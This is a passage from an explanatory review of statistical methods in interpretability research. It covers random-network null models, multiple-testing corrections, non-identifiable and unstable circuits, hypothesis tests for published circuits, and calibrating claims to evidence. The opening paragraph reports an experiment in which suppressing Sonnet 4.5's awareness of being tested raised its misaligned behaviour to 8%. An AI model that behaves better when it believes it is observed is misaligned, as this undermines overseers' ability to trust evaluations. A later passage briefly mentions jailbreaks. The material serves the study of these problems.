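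The choice between the two kinds of test matters even when the goal is practical. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, misaligned behaviour rose to 8% when researchers subtracted the direction for being tested. DeepMind's team noted that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused some of the misaligned behaviour, though they doubted this had happened. The 8% estimates how Sonnet would behave outside a test only if the subtraction changed little besides its awareness of being tested. Other researchers have argued for this reason that practical interpretability needs causal inference.

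## Random networks and the proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis methods at the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict what the photographs showed. The analysis had tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the brain scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests.

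*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers make similar mistakes and proposes that they treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would then have to say what they are estimating and how uncertain they are. They would also compare their result with a null model, a system known to lack the property they claim to have found.

### Six hundred tests on a random network

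The paper's counterpart to the salmon is a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over each sentence. In each layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most and tested whether a sentence's position along each direction correlated with its sentiment. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level.

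If no effect exists, a test at the 5% level still gives a positive result 5% of the time. Someone who tested 50 directions in each of 12 layers would run 600 tests and get about 30 false findings. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 is enough for a positive result. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00008 and raises the required correlation to about 0.23. The chance of any false finding among the 600 tests is then at most 5%. *Dead Salmons* deliberately omits this correction and says its correlations would probably not be significant with it.

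The paper also reports that a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would not necessarily remove this result. Even a random network's activations depend on its input, so a probe can learn that sentences containing "awful" are usually negative. The association is real, and more data would make it more statistically significant. The only mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

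To test that conclusion, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on many random copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

Suppose a probe gets 70% on the trained network, where guessing would get 50%. If 6 of 100 random copies also reach 70%, p is 7/101, or about 0.07, and the result isn't significant.

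*Dead Salmons* applied this test to the trained BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random copies. Probes on every layer did much better than chance at detecting sentiment, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The trained network's advantage did grow in later layers, so these results don't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

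A third experiment trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it processed their names. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes on the same vectors after they had passed through randomised layers explained about 38%. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its word vectors. Comparing the probes with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much it had learned.

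Earlier studies had already used saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction to produce plausible explanations of random networks. The new proposal is to compare trained networks with random ones routinely. Twenty random copies are enough for a single test, since the lowest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below 0.05. But a researcher who ran 600 tests and applied the Bonferroni threshold to each would need 11,999 copies. If the researcher instead recorded only the best of the 600 scores for each network, twenty copies would be enough to test whether the trained network's best score is unusually high.

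### Four ways an explanation can fail

*Dead Salmons* separates four problems that researchers often describe together as fragility.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance features of the data or the random seed | A different sample of prompts gives a different circuit |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No small circuit reproduces the behaviour |
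| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits both reproduce the behaviour |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | The researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another | A probe can read verb tense, and the researcher reports that the network uses it |

The random BERT is an example of both estimation error and a mismatch. Standard statistical methods deal with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because more data of the same kind can't resolve it.

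To say when an explanation is identifiable, the paper describes every interpretability task by three choices. Researchers choose the queries the explanation should answer, such as what the network will output if someone disables a certain attention head. They also choose which forms of explanation to admit, such as circuits or linear probes, and how to measure error. Each explanation then has an expected error:

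expected error = average over queries of the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

The task is identifiable if a single admissible explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. Familiar scores can be written in terms of this error. For a probe, each query is a set of activations to label, and the error is the share labeled incorrectly. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 minus the expected error when the queries are swaps of activations between inputs.

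*Dead Salmons* illustrates non-identifiability with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets the units outside it to zero. The table shows how often each circuit's output differs from the network's when half of the inputs are 1.

| Units in the circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
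|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without interventions, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both units are all perfect. A rule that prefers the smallest circuit would reject the one with both units, but it could not choose between the other two because the network treats A and B identically. When one unit at a time is set to 1, only the circuit with both units remains perfect.

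The paper calls this overdetermination, meaning that the network has several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods such as circuit discovery, and the remedy is to use more searching queries. Predictive methods such as probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders suffer mainly from underspecification, in which many different explanations fit the observed data. For this, the paper proposes allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting a probe's size. In practice the two remedies overlap, since one extra query would have exposed the underspecified surrogate in the bank example.

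Bordt and colleagues, who compare explanations to summary statistics, don't require causal queries. *Dead Salmons* accepts this for explanations that only describe a model's outputs. But a claim that a component carries out a step in a computation is about interventions, so a summary of the outputs can't test it.

### Counting rival explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for rival explanations in networks small enough to examine almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could do this by checking for "either input, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

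They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the activations, or more than 45,000 in total. In a second search, they began with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

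When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks with none. No network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

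These counts are less alarming than they look, partly because two explanations count as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so few inputs can expose a wrong explanation. A language model processes far more varied inputs, which might rule out many of the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

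They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that works, which is reasonable if the rival explanations make the same predictions in every case that matters. But the rival circuits in the network with units A and B made different predictions when somebody intervened on a single unit.

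### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Researchers usually report one circuit without indicating how much it might have varied. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit as an estimate and measure its variability. The circuit is based on the average effect of each connection over all prompts of a certain kind, which researchers estimate from a sample of those prompts.

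They first used patching to calculate the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a circuit-finding method keeps some connections and drops others, so small errors can move connections near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

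To see how much this mattered, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, drawing 100 datasets at random, with replacement, from the original prompts and finding a circuit for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. They also tried new prompts from the same source, and paraphrases. The table shows averages over GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

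| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Circuit and model give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits each have 20 connections, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 14. The circuits from resampled datasets may have varied most because those datasets repeat some prompts and omit others, and so contain fewer distinct prompts. Paraphrasing covered only two of the three tasks, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

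The choice of method could matter even more than the sample. One task asks the model for a year later than the one in the prompt. On this task, changing two settings produced circuits for the chat version of Llama with 28 and 10 connections, only three of which were shared (an overlap of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so a researcher had no reason to prefer either. The lowest overlap on the indirect-object task was 0.071, but that comparison is less informative because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation.

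Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They point out that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since larger samples or better approximations might make the results more stable. Their measure also counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score low if its peripheral connections vary.

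*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) uses a less demanding measure by checking whether two defensible analyses attribute a behaviour to the same band of layers. With circuit size held fixed, 27% of pairs disagreed. That exceeded the threshold for an unacceptable rate, which was set before the analysis was run.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

A circuit can be stable and still be wrong. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common beliefs about circuits into statistical tests:

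- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the model is to outscore the circuit.
- **Independence:** once someone removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, they added random ones to the circuit and removed them again.

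The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" as "Dursley" when the name appeared earlier. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
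| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object and later-year circuits come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, or about 50% from the later-year circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

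The indirect-object and later-year circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

A bad circuit could pass the strict test for equivalence or independence if a study uses too few prompts, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test can also be too harsh, because it counts how often the circuit scores lower than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored a tiny amount lower on nearly every prompt would fail.

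### Matching claims to evidence

Many of these problems would do less harm if researchers claimed only what they had tested. Joshi and colleagues use the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy to show what this would involve, with a language model's refusal of harmful requests as the example.

At the level of association, a successful probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from a layer's activations. At the level of intervention, if a researcher changes the activations and the model refuses more often, that supports a claim about the effect of the change under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

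At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes one successful jailbreak and asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The researcher can test a change by rerunning the prompt with it, but the result applies only to that prompt unless the researcher has a model of how the mechanism works on other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely. They attribute the gap between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

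Joshi and colleagues accept that a method's success may be enough for exploratory work, and they list some successes, such as helping grandmasters improve with concepts extracted from a chess program. But edits to a model's facts can fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. When safety is at stake, people therefore need to know what a method's success depends on. The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's proxy tasks, because success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the real goal.

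DeepMind's team partly agrees, since it tells researchers to look for such failures. A proof of identifiability also depends on stated conditions, which researchers still have to check. For example, Joshi and colleagues describe a method that provably recovers concepts from pairs of texts in which those concepts change. The method could not separate sentiment from topic if the two always changed together in the data.

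Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and grade four kinds of method against this standard. One of these methods, the concept bottleneck model, must predict concepts chosen by experts and then base its answer on them.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
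| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. The grades are judgements, and some are debatable. Jain and Wallace, for example, tested the claim that attention weights explain predictions, and their results largely contradicted it. The table does not include circuit discovery.

Lee and colleagues use "predictive" in the scientific sense, where a prediction states what should happen under specified conditions if a theory is right. In machine learning, a prediction is whatever a model outputs. Their example is a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might respond to doctors or to men. Both explanations fit the training data equally well, but they predict different responses to a sentence with a female doctor.

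Statisticians have begun to suggest tools. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) worry that many findings about circuits are based on a few examples that researchers may have cherry-picked. They propose measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, much as statisticians measure how much variance a regression explains. They also suggest adapting methods that infer a network of relationships from data, and multiple-testing procedures for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

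Bonferroni can be too strict for that kind of screening, because it is designed to avoid even one false finding. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. If 90 of 600 tests were significant at the 5% level and 30 of those were false, the share would be a third. One way to control the rate is with knockoffs, fake variables that resemble the real ones but have no connection of their own with the outcome. Each knockoff serves as a baseline for a single variable, as a random copy does for a whole network. If a method picks out the fakes about as often as the real variables, its findings are probably false.

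Maleki and colleagues offer these as suggestions for research and do not test them on language models. Variance explained would also depend on the choice of ablation, as faithfulness scores do.

### What would change in practice

The proposals would narrow some of the field's most common claims and add experiments to support stronger ones.

| Common claim | What the evidence supports | Added experiment | Main cost |
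|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents sentiment here | A probe can read sentiment from this layer | Probe random copies, then remove the information and check the output | At least 20 more probes |
| This is the circuit for the task | This circuit matches the model on these prompts, with this ablation | Repeat with 100 resampled datasets and other ablations | Repeated searches |
| The model needs this component | Patching it is enough to change the output | Disable it alone and with possible backups | Many combinations |
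| These autoencoder features are the model's concepts | These features reconstruct the activations | Compare with a random network, then change the features | A new autoencoder for each random network |
| The model has an honesty variable | Adding this direction changes its behaviour on the tested prompts | Try new kinds of prompts and look for side effects | New data and grading |

*Dead Salmons* argues that testing explanations against null models takes only modest computation. Most interpretability methods are applied to a model that is already trained, so researchers don't have to retrain it. Some null models, such as shuffled labels or a random rotation of one layer's activations, require at most one extra run of the network.

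Patching every connection exactly takes two runs per connection for each prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for a network with about 32,500 connections and 100 prompts. Once a researcher has saved the results for each prompt, resampling the prompts only requires averaging the saved numbers again. Reporting uncertainty about the sample therefore takes little extra computation, but trying other ablations requires patching everything again.

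*Dead Salmons* does not require this of exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, or of studies of how well people understand explanations. It also does not require every paper to use its notation, as long as the researchers could state their queries, admissible forms and error measure if asked.

### Objections to the proposals

The right null model depends on the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether a result depends on training at all. Randomising only the upper layers, as in the experiment on place names, tests whether those layers add anything to the word vectors. Comparing the network with a partly trained copy tests whether the result depends on the later stages of training.

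The choice of random circuits for comparison can reverse a conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, circuits found by standard methods at first seemed less stable than random ones. Analyses disagreed in 73% of pairs for the standard methods and 68% for the random circuits. But random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touched every component of the model, so they always supported the same claim. When the study compared circuits of equal size, analyses disagreed in 27% of pairs for the standard methods and 38% for the random circuits.

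*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data and reports that the choice of null was among the study's most consequential decisions. The weakest null shuffled each feature across genes. A stricter one compared only pairs of genes whose activity was similarly correlated, so that this correlation could not explain the result. Using several nulls helps, but *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) warns that researchers choose a finite set of nulls, and a method that rejects all of them may still accept another. If a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, that shows training made a difference, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

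Researchers could also choose a framing that favours their explanation, and *Dead Salmons* concedes that its framework does not prevent this. In the network with units A and B, someone who allowed only the circuits "A" and "neither", and asked no questions about interventions, would get a unique answer with no measured error, but it would be wrong about B. The paper's safeguard is to have researchers disclose their framing, so that a reader who saw the list of allowed circuits would notice that B was missing. That works when there are four possible circuits, but few readers could spot a missing option among the possible explanations of a language model.

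Another reason for caution is that psychologists had routinely used significance tests for decades before many of their findings failed to replicate. One cause was that researchers could analyse the same data in several ways and report whichever gave a significant result. If no effect exists, someone who tries ten independent analyses at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Interpretability researchers have at least as much freedom, since they choose the prompts, layers, ablation and circuit-finding method. They could add p-values to their papers and still choose the analysis that gives the lowest one.

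Psychologists responded by registering their analyses in advance, using larger samples and correcting for multiple tests. *Dead Salmons* recommends similar reforms for interpretability. They should be easier to enforce there, because outsiders with access to the same model can rerun an experiment exactly and try the analyses that the original researchers left out.
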